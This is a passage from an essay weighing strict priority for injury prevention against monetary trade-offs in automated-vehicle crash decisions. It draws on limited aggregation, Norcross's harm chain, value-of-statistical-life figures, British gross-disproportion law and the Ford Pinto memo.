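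Probability by grade seems the best of these measures, but it has problems. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) counts an event whenever at least one person suffers an injury of a given grade, so a crash that seriously injures six people counts the same as one that injures one. A more precise estimate can also make the choice less fair. By Monfort and Mueller's formula, a 30 km/h impact has about a 30% chance of seriously injuring or killing a 70-year-old, compared with 11% for a 25-year-old. A planner that used age would steer towards the younger person. Goodall similarly objects that a system that minimises damage would aim for a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without. The German ban on weighting people by personal characteristics would arguably require a designer to leave age out and accept a less accurate prediction.

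### What the sensors cannot show

All these measures depend on the vehicle correctly detecting where people are. In the van example the parked cars are empty, but a real van's sensors might miss someone behind tinted glass or a child lying on a back seat. Suppose hitting an occupied car would injure the occupant 30% of the time. Swerving lowers the cyclist's risk by 1.9 percentage points, so it reduces expected injuries only if the expected number of people in the cars is below about 0.063. If the van would hit four cars and each has a 2% chance of containing one person, the expected number is 0.08, and braking is safer.

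The system can also fail to recognise people in plain view. Koopman and Widen warn that if the training data contain too few people in yellow clothing, software might not recognise a construction worker as a person. Giving priority to people does not protect that worker, because the system makes the mistake before it applies the priority. The danger is smaller if the system allows for doubt about every object, but then a strict ranking can never treat a closed car as mere property, because someone might be inside.

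## Arguments for giving injury prevention strict priority

Four arguments could justify putting the prevention of injury before the protection of property. They concern how one person's loss compares with another's, whether money can undo an injury, whether a human body has a price, and how far the public can rely on a manufacturer's calculations.

### Comparing losses person by person

The best-known example comes from T. M. Scanlon's 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, in a passage quoted in *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006). Electrical equipment in a television station's transmitter room has fallen on Jones's arm, mashing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. To free him, the station would have to switch off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match. The match will last another hour, and Jones's injury won't get worse if he waits. Scanlon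 thinks the station should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. Bertram doubted that most people would agree.

The argument behind the example has three premises:

1. People can object to a decision only on the basis of what they themselves stand to lose.
2. The way to settle a conflict is to compare these losses one pair at a time, and to side with whoever has the most at stake.
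3. No single viewer stands to lose anything close to what Jones is suffering.

Jones therefore has the stronger claim in every comparison, however large the audience is. Likewise, preventing a cyclist's broken leg would take priority over sparing 10,000 customers a ten-minute parcel delay each.

As it stands, the argument wrongly implies that there is no reason to save five people rather than one. Suppose the tide is rising around one stranger on a rock and five on another, and a boat can reach only one rock. Each of the five has as much at stake as the one, so comparing them one against one always gives a tie. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) says he was wrong to rule out adding up losses altogether. He now thinks losses can be added up, but only if they are relevant to the decision. The television company owes its viewers an uninterrupted match, so their numbers matter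 when it schedules maintenance. Jones's pain cancels that obligation, which leaves nothing to add up. On this view, a delivery company could count its customers' lost time when it plans routes, but not when a cyclist is lying in the road.

Views of this kind are known as limited aggregation. Voorhoeve's *Why sore throats don't aggregate against a life, but arms do* discusses a simple version from the philosopher Frances Kamm. She argues that anyone who is otherwise fine has a duty to put up with a sore throat if that would save a stranger's life. If each person has this duty, no number of sore throats can outweigh the life.

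Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, proposed a fuller principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, sets it out for decisions about health:

- Everyone whose health is at stake has a claim, and claims compete when it is impossible to satisfy them all.
- A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off they would be without it.
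- A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.
- The right choice satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

To decide whether a claim is relevant, Voorhoeve asks whether people could permissibly put their own loss ahead of the stranger's. Someone may use their own resources to avoid paraplegia even if a stranger dies as a result, but nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache. Enough cases of paraplegia can therefore outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list, 64% gave this pair of answers. Another 31% thought no number of either could outweigh a death. Voorhoeve warns that people with an interest in the question were probably over-represented.

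This principle supports priority for serious injuries, but not for every injury over every material loss. *On Limited Aggregation* restates it for well-being in general, which lets financial losses count too. Suppose the van can avoid bruising a cyclist's shin only by destroying an uninsured food truck that is its owner's whole livelihood. Nobody may ruin a stranger to avoid a bruise of their own, so by Voorhoeve's test the bruise isn't relevant when weighed against the owner's much greater loss, and neither are a hundred bruised shins. Strict priority for all injuries would still require the van to destroy the truck.

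Small losses can also add up within one life. Scanlon points out that a sacrifice that hardly matters once may be a serious burden if following a principle means making it repeatedly. If more cautious machines delayed someone by ten seconds, twenty times a day, the delays would add up to about 42 days over fifty years. One person bears all of this loss, so it counts in full when we compare losses person by person, where it is much less serious than a death but arguably more serious than a bruise.

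### The chain from death to a headache

The main objection to any absolute break between grave and trivial harms comes from Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*. His target is the belief that one death is worse than any number of mild headaches. He starts at death and goes down in small steps. Some number of severe mutilations is worse than one death. Some larger number of slightly lesser injuries is worse than those mutilations. The steps continue through broken and sprained ankles until they reach headaches:

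$$1\text{ death} < n_1\text{ mutilations} < \dots < n_{m-1}\text{ sprained ankles} < n_m\text{ headaches}$$

Here $<$ means "is less bad than". If this relation is transitive, so that $A < C$ whenever $A < B$ and $B < C$, then some finite number of headaches is worse than a death.

Each step is hard to reject on its own. Someone who rejects the last one, for example, has to accept that a single sprained ankle is worse than billions of headaches.

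The last step goes from headaches to material cost. Most people would put up with an hour's mild headache for some sum, perhaps 50 euros, so it seems that enough people losing 50 euros each would be worse than one headache. Strict priority for all injuries rules out this step, which may be the easiest to accept. Limited aggregation allows it, because the step it rules out is higher up, among the serious injuries.

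If it takes ten of each lesser harm to outweigh one of the next more serious harm, a chain of ten steps ends with ten billion headaches outweighing one death. That is more than one headache for every person alive, so the conclusion might never affect a real decision. It would still mean that life has a very large but finite weight relative to headaches, rather than absolute priority over them.

One way to resist the argument is to deny one of its steps. The obvious one to deny is the step from death to a lesser injury, since death takes away everything a person has. Norcross replies that one death would then be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. Kamm comes fairly close to accepting this. She holds that it is not appropriate to save even 10,000 people from paraplegia instead of saving a life. Voorhoeve finds that absurd as a policy for a health service.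 A vehicle that strictly ranked every grade of injury would have to deny a step at each boundary between grades.

Another way is to deny that "worse than" is transitive. Voorhoeve assumes, for the sake of argument, that a thousand cases of paraplegia outweigh one death and that a billion lost fingers outweigh a thousand cases of paraplegia, although no number of lost fingers outweighs a death. These verdicts form a circle. Norcross describes a tram driver who must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches. If these options form a similar circle, there is always a better option than the one the driver chooses, so no choice is permissible.

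Voorhoeve's principle avoids that deadlock because the strongest claim present determines which others count. When all three groups need help, the lost fingers don't count, and the rescuer prevents the paraplegia. If nobody is in danger of dying, the rescuer saves the fingers. The choice between fingers and paraplegia therefore depends on whether the rescuer could also prevent a death, even though the rescuer wouldn't choose to prevent it.

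Voorhoeve answers that promises work in the same way. Someone with a spare room may keep it empty, though taking in an asylum seeker would be admirable. If an old friend then asks for a stay the owner once promised, the owner may no longer keep the room empty, but may still give it to the asylum seeker instead of the friend. This is a good answer for people, but the pattern is awkward for software. A planner that samples possible paths could switch between two manoeuvres just because its sample included a third, which it then rejected.

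The philosopher Larry Temkin gives a separate reason to doubt transitivity. Two years of torture seem better than four years of slightly milder pain, which seem better than eight years of still milder pain. After enough doublings, the pain is only a hangnail's, but it lasts more than 32 million years. Most people would still prefer the hangnail to the torture. Norcross doesn't trust that reaction because nobody can picture a life so long that two years of it is proportionally the same as 2.6 minutes of an eighty-year life.

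Limited aggregation also has trouble when groups merge. In *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Hart discusses Joe Horton's argument that some versions let two losing groups beat two winning groups when the losers combine and the winners combine, while other versions let a losing group overtake a winning one even though the winner gained more and stronger claims. Hart argues that neither problem is fatal.

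The remaining reply is to accept a vague border. Perhaps no exact point separates injuries that headaches can outweigh from injuries that they can't, just as no exact number of grains makes a heap of sand. Norcross argues that the chain must still contain a first harm that is no longer definitely worse than any number of headaches, and that the step down to it can't be definitely correct. A defender can accept this, because admitting that one step is doubtful is a much smaller concession than calling it false. A machine would still need a definite line, so its designers would have to choose a point within the unclear range, as legislators do when they set a voting age.

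### Property can be replaced

If a van wrecks a parked car, the owner can use the compensation to buy a similar one and end up roughly where they started. Compensation can't do the same for someone who loses a hand. A loss that money can make up for is less serious than one it can't, so a machine that must either injure someone or damage property should damage the property.

Insurance strengthens the argument by dividing large losses into small ones. If 10,000 policyholders share the 30,000 euros of damage in the van example, each pays three euros. It would be wrong to let a stranger break a leg to save three euros, so by Voorhoeve's test these losses would be irrelevant however many policyholders there were. The owner of the uninsured food truck, however, would bear the whole loss alone.

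The strongest objection is that some property is irreplaceable, while some injuries heal or can be compensated. A bruise heals within a couple of weeks, and many people would accept a few hundred euros for one. Money can't restore a sculptor's life's work or the only photographs of a dead child. Compensation also only shifts the cost of a wrecked car to whoever pays for the new one.

A defender of strict priority can reply that an autonomous van can rarely detect what is inside the objects around it. Most property on a street is replaceable, and most serious injuries cause some harm that money can't repair, so putting people first is a sensible presumption. Designers could treat known exceptions, such as museums, separately.

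That reply makes the priority a rule of thumb. A loss also isn't necessarily enormous just because money can't undo it, since a cheap souvenir may be irreplaceable too. The argument does show that the exchange rate should be higher than a typical compensation payment, because the payment leaves part of the harm unrepaired. That could justify a very high rate for a lost hand and a modest one for a bruise.

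### Bodies without a price

Immanuel Kant argued in 1785 that a thing with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, but that a person has a dignity above all price. The argument for strict priority is that if no sum of money is equivalent to an injury, no saving can justify injuring someone.

The claim that injury and material loss are incomparable doesn't support giving injury prevention strict priority. Two things are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equal, and Norcross shows that this gives neither one priority. Suppose a van must either brake or swerve, where one action would injure a cyclist and the other would cause 30,000 euros of damage, and these outcomes are incomparable. The van may do either if an action is permissible whenever no alternative is better, but it may do neither if a permissible action must be at least as good as every alternative.

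*Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) distinguishes incommensurability from a ban on certain trade-offs by the assumption of standard decision theory that each violates. Incommensurability violates completeness, the assumption that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good, while a ban on certain trade-offs violates continuity, roughly the assumption that enough of one good can always make up for a loss of another.

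*How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith, 2025) models values with several separate dimensions, none of which reduces to another. A defender of strict priority could supply the missing premise by putting bodily integrity and property on different dimensions and ranking bodily integrity first. That would give strict priority, but dignity explains only why the dimensions are separate. The ranking needs its own defence, and it is hardest to defend for minor injuries such as bruises.

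People also seem to trade their own safety for other goods. Roofers accept a risk of falling in return for wages, and cyclists accept a risk of injury to save time. One answer is that a person's willingness to make such a trade does not entitle others to impose it. Scanlon makes a similar point about organs. One person might sensibly give up the right to keep an organ in return for the right to demand one when in need, and another might sensibly refuse. A rule imposing the exchange on everyone would remove that choice.

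This matters for driverless vehicles because the person at risk is often not the one who would save the money. If the van brakes to avoid a repair bill, the operator saves the money and the cyclist bears the extra risk. Norcross similarly observes that the victims of higher speed limits include pedestrians, children, and people who never go near a car but die from exhaust pollution. But because most people accept higher limits anyway, he concludes that they already allow convenience to outweigh some deaths.

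The parked cars' owners complicate this argument, since they gain nothing from the delivery either. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* argues that rules for minimising harm neglect the difference between people involved in an impending crash and people outside it. The cyclist is involved but the owners may be nowhere near, so a van that swerves moves a loss from someone already in danger to people who were not.

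The best answer is for the operator to pay for the cars, so that the business that profits from the delivery bears its cost. The operator couldn't take on someone's broken leg in the same way. But this answer works only if the owners are actually compensated, and it doesn't cover someone who rides in their own car and accepts a slightly higher risk to arrive sooner.

### Predictability and the manufacturer's incentives

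The last argument is about the people who write the software. It doesn't require an injury to be worse than every material cost, and it runs as follows:

1. People who share a street with machines need good reason to expect that the machines won't injure them to save money.
2. A machine that makes an exception whenever the sums favour one cannot give them that confidence.
3. The sums depend on an exchange rate that outsiders rarely see and that the manufacturer gains by setting low.
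4. Strict priority has no exchange rate to set.

The first two premises resemble Scanlon's account of promises. If people could break a promise whenever doing so would help someone else more, promises would be worthless. So people have reason to want a principle that holds even in some cases where breaking it would do more good. A pedestrian has a similar reason to want a firm rule about the van.

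The van example illustrates the incentive in the third premise. Suppose the operator has to pay for any cars the van hits, and a court would award an injured cyclist 200,000 euros. Braking instead of swerving adds 0.019 expected injuries, which would cost the operator 3,800 euros on average, compared with 30,000 euros for the cars. An operator that cared only about money would make the van brake every time. Over 1,000 such emergencies, that would mean 19 more injuries. Critics accused Ford of making a similar calculation about the Pinto's fuel tank in the 1970s.

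A ranking is also easy to test. An inspector could simulate the van example with higher and higher repair bills. If the van brakes at any of them, it isn't following strict priority.

The strongest objection is that a regulator could get the same benefits by publishing a high exchange rate. At 2 million euros per injury, the van should swerve if the damage is below 38,000 euros, and an inspector could test that just as easily. The manufacturer couldn't lower the rate, and pedestrians would know what to expect. Scanlon's account of promises doesn't require a rule without exceptions either, since someone may break a promise when a third party is in serious need.

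Under strict priority, a manufacturer could also still adjust other numbers, such as the estimated chance of injury. If the software put that chance at 0.1% for both braking and swerving, the van would brake to save money. Strict priority also doesn't settle how to choose between people, so a manufacturer could still favour its own customers. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) points to the gain in safety for everyone if vehicles minimise harm instead of always protecting their occupants.

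A defender of strict priority can reply that a published rate for trading injury against money is harder to protect from lobbying than a ban on such trades. Manufacturers could press for a lower rate every few years, and each cut would look small. Removing the ban would be much more visible. This is a reasonable political judgement, but whether it holds depends on the country and the regulator.

### Which arguments support strict priority

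Only two of these arguments can support a priority that no reduction in material loss, however large, could override. Comparing losses person by person can do so if one of the replies to Norcross's chain succeeds, but it gives priority to whoever has the most at stake. It would therefore put deaths and serious injuries ahead of small losses to many people, but it would sometimes put a person facing financial ruin ahead of a person facing a bruise. The argument from dignity could cover every injury, but only with the added premise that bodily integrity outranks property.

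Property can be replaced, which supports a high exchange rate between injury and material loss. That rate should rise with the part of an injury that money cannot repair. One person often bears the risk while another saves the money, which also supports a high rate because it justifies giving the victim's loss extra weight, but not ignoring every other loss. The argument from predictability supports a simple public rule that the manufacturer cannot change, such as strict priority or a high rate set by a regulator.

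## Arguments for weighing injury against cost

A regulator that wants to publish a monetary value for preventing injury needs a figure it can defend. Governments already use one, the value of a statistical life, to decide which junctions to rebuild and which safety rules to impose.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose a crash barrier would cut the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 drivers. On average it would prevent one death, although nobody could know whose. If the drivers would pay $50 each for the barrier, they would pay $5 million together, and that total is the value of a statistical life (VSL). The figures come from OECD's *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation*, which divides what people will pay by the reduction in risk they get for it:

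$$\text{VSL} = \frac{\$50}{0.00001} = \$5\text{ million}$$

The drivers in this example have not put a price on being killed. Someone might gladly pay $50 for the barrier but refuse any sum in exchange for certain death. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for judging public spending, likewise says that its own version of the figure "is not the value of a life".

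Economists estimate willingness to pay in two main ways. One is to ask people, for example, what they would pay for a measure that would prevent one death a year in a city of 10,000. However, respondents don't have to pay the amounts they name. The other is to infer it from behavior, for example from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. This money is actually paid, but workers may misjudge the risks, and the studies leave out children and pensioners.

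Estimates of the value of a statistical life vary widely. The OECD describes an Australian wage study by Reynolds, Nahm and MacMillan (2022) that produced values from 9.7 to 34.9 million Australian dollars, depending on the model. A study of American house prices by Bishop and colleagues (2024) implies less than $3.5 million for a 67-year-old. An official value therefore depends partly on which studies officials trust.

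The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The British figure is about a quarter of that. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A4.1 Social Impact Appraisal* (2022) starts from £1 million at 1997 prices and raises it as incomes grow. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices* puts the result at £2,411,659 at 2023 prices, including lost output and medical costs.

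Both governments value an injury at a fraction of a death. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* sets a fraction for each grade of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, while Britain uses only two classes of injury. In the van example, swerving avoids 0.019 expected injuries, so it can justify damage of at most 0.019 times the value of one injury. The 30,000 euros of damage is roughly $35,000 or £26,000.

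| Injury to the cyclist | Share of a death | Official value | Most damage worth causing | Van's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: minor | 0.3% | $42,600 | $810 | Brake |
| US: moderate | 4.7% | $667,400 | $12,700 | Brake |
| US: serious | 10.5% | $1,491,000 | $28,300 | Brake |
| US: severe | 26.6% | $3,777,200 | $71,800 | Swerve |
| US: critical | 59.3% | $8,420,600 | $160,000 | Swerve |
| US: death | 100% | $14,200,000 | $269,800 | Swerve |
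| Britain: slight | 0.9% | £20,892 | £400 | Brake |
| Britain: serious | 11.2% | £271,003 | £5,100 | Brake |
| Britain: death | 100% | £2,411,659 | £45,800 | Swerve |

The van's software can't predict which injury it would cause, so it has to use an average. In the German cyclist model described earlier, someone hurt at 50 km/h has a 59% chance of more than a minor injury and a 2.5% chance of dying. If every survivable injury above minor counts as serious, the average injury is valued at about £222,000 using British figures and $1.2 million using American ones. Swerving is then worth about £4,200 or $23,000, and the van brakes in both countries. Many people will find that result uncomfortable, but a supporter of weighing has to accept it or argue for higher values.

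HM Treasury also warns that its values are "not intended for use in emergency or rescue contexts". That fits the earlier comparison between the cyclist and trapped miners, but a supporter of weighing can reply that the programmer isn't in an emergency. When the programmer writes the rule, the cyclist is anyone who might fall in front of a van in the fleet, and the figures measure small risks spread over many people. That reply seems right about choosing a rule, but it leaves out the value people may place on knowing that nobody will weigh the cost of helping them in an emergency.

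### Willingness to pay and income

Richer people will pay more for the same cut in risk. The OECD reports a survey of Kuwaiti citizens that valued a statistical life at $18 million to $32 million, two to three times the values used in the United States. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to income. A van that weighed injuries by each person's willingness to pay would therefore steer towards poorer people rather than richer ones.

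Governments avoid this by giving everyone in the country the same average value, but the values still differ between countries. If the injury would be fatal and the damage came to $100,000, the van should swerve under the American value but brake under the British one.

Income affects the other side of the scales too. Goodall objects that a vehicle minimising cost in dollars would hit the cheaper of two cars, whose owner is probably poorer. HM Treasury has a standard correction for this kind of problem, which multiplies a group's gains and losses by a welfare weight:

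$$w = \left(\frac{\text{median income of the country}}{\text{median income of the group}}\right)^{1.3}$$

For people on half the median income, the weight is $2^{1.3}$, or about 2.5. Damage of 15,000 euros to their car then counts as about 37,000 euros, so it outweighs 30,000 euros of damage to the car of someone on the median income.

The same weight can correct willingness to pay. The Department for Transport assumes that the value of preventing a death grows over time with income raised to the power 1.3. If it varies between people in the same way, someone on half the median income would pay about 41% as much as someone on the median. Multiplying by the weight raises this to 100%, so equal risks count equally whoever bears them. This answers the objection in principle, but a van cannot determine what the owner of a parked car earns, so a regulator would have to use averages.

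### Everyday trades of safety for time and money

The most familiar argument for weighing starts from how people already live:

1. Nearly everyone accepts small risks of injury, to themselves and others, to save time or money.
2. If strict priority were correct, nearly everyone would be acting wrongly almost all the time.
3. It is more likely that strict priority is mistaken.

Speed limits are the best-documented case. In 1987 the US government let states raise the limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour. In *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004) estimated that speeds rose by about 4% and fatality rates by roughly 35% in states that raised the limit. Drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each extra death. At average wages, that time was worth about $1.5 million in 1997 dollars.

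The decision to drive involves the same trade-off. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. If preventing a death is valued at $14.2 million, the risk of death on a ten-mile trip amounts to about $1.70, so the trip is worth making to save $20 on groceries. If preventing injury had strict priority over saving money, no saving on groceries could justify the trip.

A defender of strict priority can reply that common behaviour may be wrong. Drink-driving was once common, and states may have raised their speed limits without thinking hard about the deaths. But this is a stronger objection to a particular speed limit than to weighing in general. People who know the figures, including road-safety engineers, don't usually campaign for a limit of 10 miles per hour on motorways.

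The OECD lists safer cars, helmets and fire alarms among the things people buy to reduce small risks. This spending suggests that people don't simply ignore such risks, which weakens one argument for an acceptable-risk threshold. However, people's willingness to pay to avoid a one-in-a-million risk doesn't prove that they would treat a 2% risk to a particular cyclist in the same way.

The earlier distinction between taking a risk and imposing one applies here, though it matters less if people take turns. If everyone were sometimes the cyclist and sometimes the customer waiting for a parcel, a little extra risk in return for cheaper deliveries might leave everyone better off. Often the roles don't rotate. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department happened around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district, and that companies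 kept testing there. Adding up gains and losses across the whole city would hide this. A regulator can limit the risk in any one district, or use a higher exchange rate for people who share little of the benefit, without making the rate infinite.

### The continuity axiom

The next argument comes from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms chooses as if each outcome had a finite value and the aim were to maximise the average. One of the axioms, continuity, conflicts with strict priority. It requires that whenever $A$ is better than $B$ and $B$ is better than $C$, there are probabilities $p$ and $q$, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that

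$$pA + (1-p)C \;\succ\; B \;\succ\; qA + (1-q)C$$

Here $\succ$ means "is better than", and $pA + (1-p)C$ is a gamble that yields $A$ with probability $p$ and otherwise $C$.

Let $A$ be a trip on which nothing goes wrong, $B$ the same trip with the loss of one euro, and $C$ a trip on which a cyclist breaks a leg. The left-hand side of the axiom implies that some chance of a broken leg is small enough to accept in order to save one euro, but strict priority forbids accepting any such chance, however small.

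Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability at which risking a broken leg is exactly as bad as losing one euro. In expected utility theory, a broken leg is then $1/\varepsilon$ times as bad as losing one euro. If $\varepsilon$ is one in two million, the exchange rate is two million euros per broken leg for losses on the scale of one euro.

The continuity axiom requires a finite rate but sets no upper limit on it, so a van could satisfy the axiom and still wreck a whole street of cars to spare someone a bruise. The axiom also doesn't imply that enough material loss must outweigh an injury that is certain to happen. Suppose each further loss of property matters less than the one before, and the total badness of material loss never exceeds 1, while a broken leg has a badness of 10. No amount of material loss then outweighs a broken leg that is certain to happen, but a large enough loss does outweigh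 a 2% chance of one, which has a badness of only 0.2. Continuity is therefore compatible with putting injuries that are certain to happen ahead of any material loss, but not with giving every chance of injury that same priority.

A defender of strict priority can reject the continuity axiom without contradiction. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other axioms can be represented by giving each outcome a list of values instead of a single value. The chooser ranks the lists of expected values in lexical order, comparing the first values and using later ones only to break ties. Strict priority is the case where injury comes first and money second. These preferences are complete and transitive, so nobody can exploit the chooser through a cycle of trades.

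Ordering a book online puts strangers at a tiny extra risk of injury because a van has to deliver it. If continuity fails for injury and money, the pleasure of reading can't justify that risk, however small it is. A defender of strict priority can accept this conclusion, which few people would, or adopt a different rule for decisions under risk that disregards very small chances. Continuity seems more plausible than either a ban on ordering books or a literal strict priority, but a defender could reasonably reply that relying on continuity presupposes what is in dispute.

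### Deaths caused by spending

Money spent on removing one risk is no longer available for anything else, and some of those other uses would have saved lives. If a safety rule makes vans dearer, deliveries cost more and customers have less left for newer tyres, better food or a warmer house. Let $c$ be the cost of a measure per death it prevents, and $k$ the loss of income that leads to one extra death. For each death it prevents directly, the measure saves

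$$1 - \frac{c}{k}$$

lives overall. Once $c$ exceeds $k$, it kills more people than it saves.

Lutter, Morrall and Viscusi (1999), in *The Cost-per-Life-Saved Cutoff for Safety-Enhancing Regulations*, put $k$ at about $15 million, or roughly $30 million at today's prices. Their estimate allows for the tendency of people with lower incomes to smoke more, drink more heavily and be more overweight. Broughel and Viscusi (2021), in *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures*, put it at roughly $100 million. They divided the value of a statistical life by the share of each extra dollar that people spend on reducing their own risks. If people spend ten cents of each extra dollar this way and the value of a statistical life is $10 million, $k$ is $100 million.

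These estimates differ widely, and there is a reason to prefer the higher one. Poorer people die younger on average, but illness also makes people poorer, so the link between income and death doesn't show how many deaths a loss of income causes. Lotteries provide a better test because chance decides who becomes richer. Cesarini and colleagues (2016) followed Swedish lottery players and found no sign that winning reduced adult mortality. They could rule out an effect one-sixth as large as the association between wealth and mortality would suggest. The effect may be larger in countries with a less generous welfare state than Sweden's, but the study suggests that $k$ is high.

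There is better evidence on the effects of funding one safety measure over another. Tengs and Graham (1996), in *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving*, examined 185 American measures that together cost $21.4 billion a year and prevented about 56,700 deaths. By their estimate, spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures would have prevented about 60,200 more deaths. This argument requires only that some measures save many more lives per dollar than others and that the money could be moved between them. It doesn't depend on how income affects health.

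Using the two estimates of $k$ at today's prices, the van's 30,000 euros of damage would cause between 1/4,000 and 1/850 of an extra death on average. Swerving directly prevents about 1/2,100 of a death if 2.5% of injured cyclists die, so the estimates don't settle whether it saves lives on balance. In the variant where braking adds only a one-in-a-billion chance of injury, swerving would cause more deaths than it prevents under either estimate, because the expected number of indirect deaths is hundreds of thousands of times the risk avoided.

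A defender of strict priority could accept all of this and keep the principle, since the argument weighs lives against lives. But the van would have to count the indirect deaths, which requires an estimate of deaths per euro, so material cost would still enter the decision. The argument gives only an upper limit on spending. It shows that spending more than about $30 million, or perhaps $135 million, to prevent a death defeats its own purpose, but it doesn't support an exchange rate as low as the official $14.2 million.

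### The British test of gross disproportion

British safety law weighs risk against cost but favours the person at risk. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. Mine owners had to secure such roadways unless this was not reasonably practicable, and the Coal Board objected to the expense of shoring up every roadway in its mines.

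Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" required an owner to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The owner could leave a risk in place only by showing that these were grossly disproportionate to it. The Board hadn't shown this for the roadway, so the miner's widow won. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 adopted the phrase "reasonably practicable" and left the burden of proof on the employer.

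In symbols, an employer must adopt a measure that costs $C$ and has a safety benefit worth $B$ unless

$$C > gB$$

where $g$ is the disproportion factor. With $g = 1$, this is ordinary weighing. Neither the act nor the courts have fixed a number. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, points to factors from the 1980s inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and about 10 for high ones. For offshore oil and gas it treats 6 as the minimum.

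In the van example, whether the van brakes or swerves can depend on the factor. If the cyclist's injury would be serious by the British definition, swerving has a safety benefit of about £5,100 and costs about £26,000, roughly five times as much. The van therefore brakes if the factor is 3 and swerves if it is 6 or 10. If the injury would be slight, the van brakes under all three factors.

Britain's railways show how the test works in practice. *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (Godfrey and Hines, 2026), a letter from the rail regulator, describes decisions by Network Rail, which runs the tracks. After a collision near Salisbury, accident investigators asked Network Rail to reconsider upgrading existing equipment that guards against trains passing red signals. It concluded that the changes were not reasonably practicable and wouldn't deal with poor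 grip between wheel and rail. After two other accidents, one of them a collision with a fallen tree, it accepted recommendations on managing trackside vegetation because the safety benefit outweighed the cost. An earlier review by the regulator had found that companies applied the test inconsistently, perhaps because the law gives no value for $g$.

The European Commission took Britain to court over the test, arguing that European law made employers responsible for workers' safety without any such limit, and lost in 2007. Economists argue instead that the test can require too much spending, because paying ten times what a benefit is worth wastes money that could protect more people elsewhere. A factor of 10 allows about £24 million per death prevented, which is close to the lowest estimate of the point where spending causes as many deaths as it prevents.

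A moderate factor is easier to defend. Employers know more about their costs than regulators do and have a reason to overstate them, so it makes sense to require a safety measure even when its stated cost is somewhat higher than its benefit. The people at risk often don't share in the savings from omitting the measure, which is another reason to require it.

### The Ford Pinto memo

Whoever sets the price of an injury can also misuse it. Officials disagree about the price even without a commercial motive. In 2023 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed valuing a child's statistical life at twice an adult's, and the economist Kip Viscusi objected that there was "no sound rationale" for its approach, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). Manufacturers have a more obvious interest in the figure, and the Ford Pinto became the standard example.

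The Pinto was a small car that Ford launched in 1970, with a fuel tank behind the rear axle that could rupture and catch fire in a rear-end collision. In 1977 the journalist Mark Dowie published *Pinto Madness* in the magazine *Mother Jones*, which made a Ford cost-benefit memo famous. The memo compared the price of preventing fuel leaks with the harm from the fires that would follow without it:

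| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Benefit of prevention** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of prevention** | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

The legal scholar Gary Schwartz explained in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that Ford's engineers wrote the memo in 1973 for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to oppose a proposed rule on fuel leaks in rollovers. It covered all cars and light trucks sold in America in a year, not just the Pinto, and it didn't deal with rear-end collisions or estimate what Ford would pay in lawsuits. The $200,000 figure came from NHTSA. Schwartz was correcting the many readers who took the memo as proof that Ford had decided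 to let Pinto drivers burn because paying their families was cheaper than fixing the car.

The correction removes the worst charge against the memo, but it doesn't excuse the Pinto's design. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, a California appeal court described evidence that Ford's managers knew from crash tests how weak the fuel system was and put off improvements to save money. A package costing $15.30 a car would have made the tank safe in a rear-end collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour. In 1981 the court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages.

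The memo's result also depends heavily on the dollar values assigned to deaths and injuries. NHTSA's figure of $200,000 per death consisted mostly of lost earnings, with only $10,000 for the victim's pain and suffering. Adjusted for inflation, it is worth about $1.5 million today, roughly a ninth of the current American value of a statistical life. If the memo's values for deaths and injuries are raised about ninefold, the benefits come to about $440 million, more than three times the cost, and the calculation supports the rule that Ford used it to oppose.

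## Strict priority when injury is only a probability

Under strict priority, Ford would not have put a price on a burn death, so it could not have set that price too low. But the rule also has a weakness when injuries are uncertain, as they nearly always are.

In the variant of the van example where both manoeuvres carry about a 0.1% chance of injuring the cyclist, strict priority requires the van to cause 30,000 euros of damage because braking is riskier by one in a billion.

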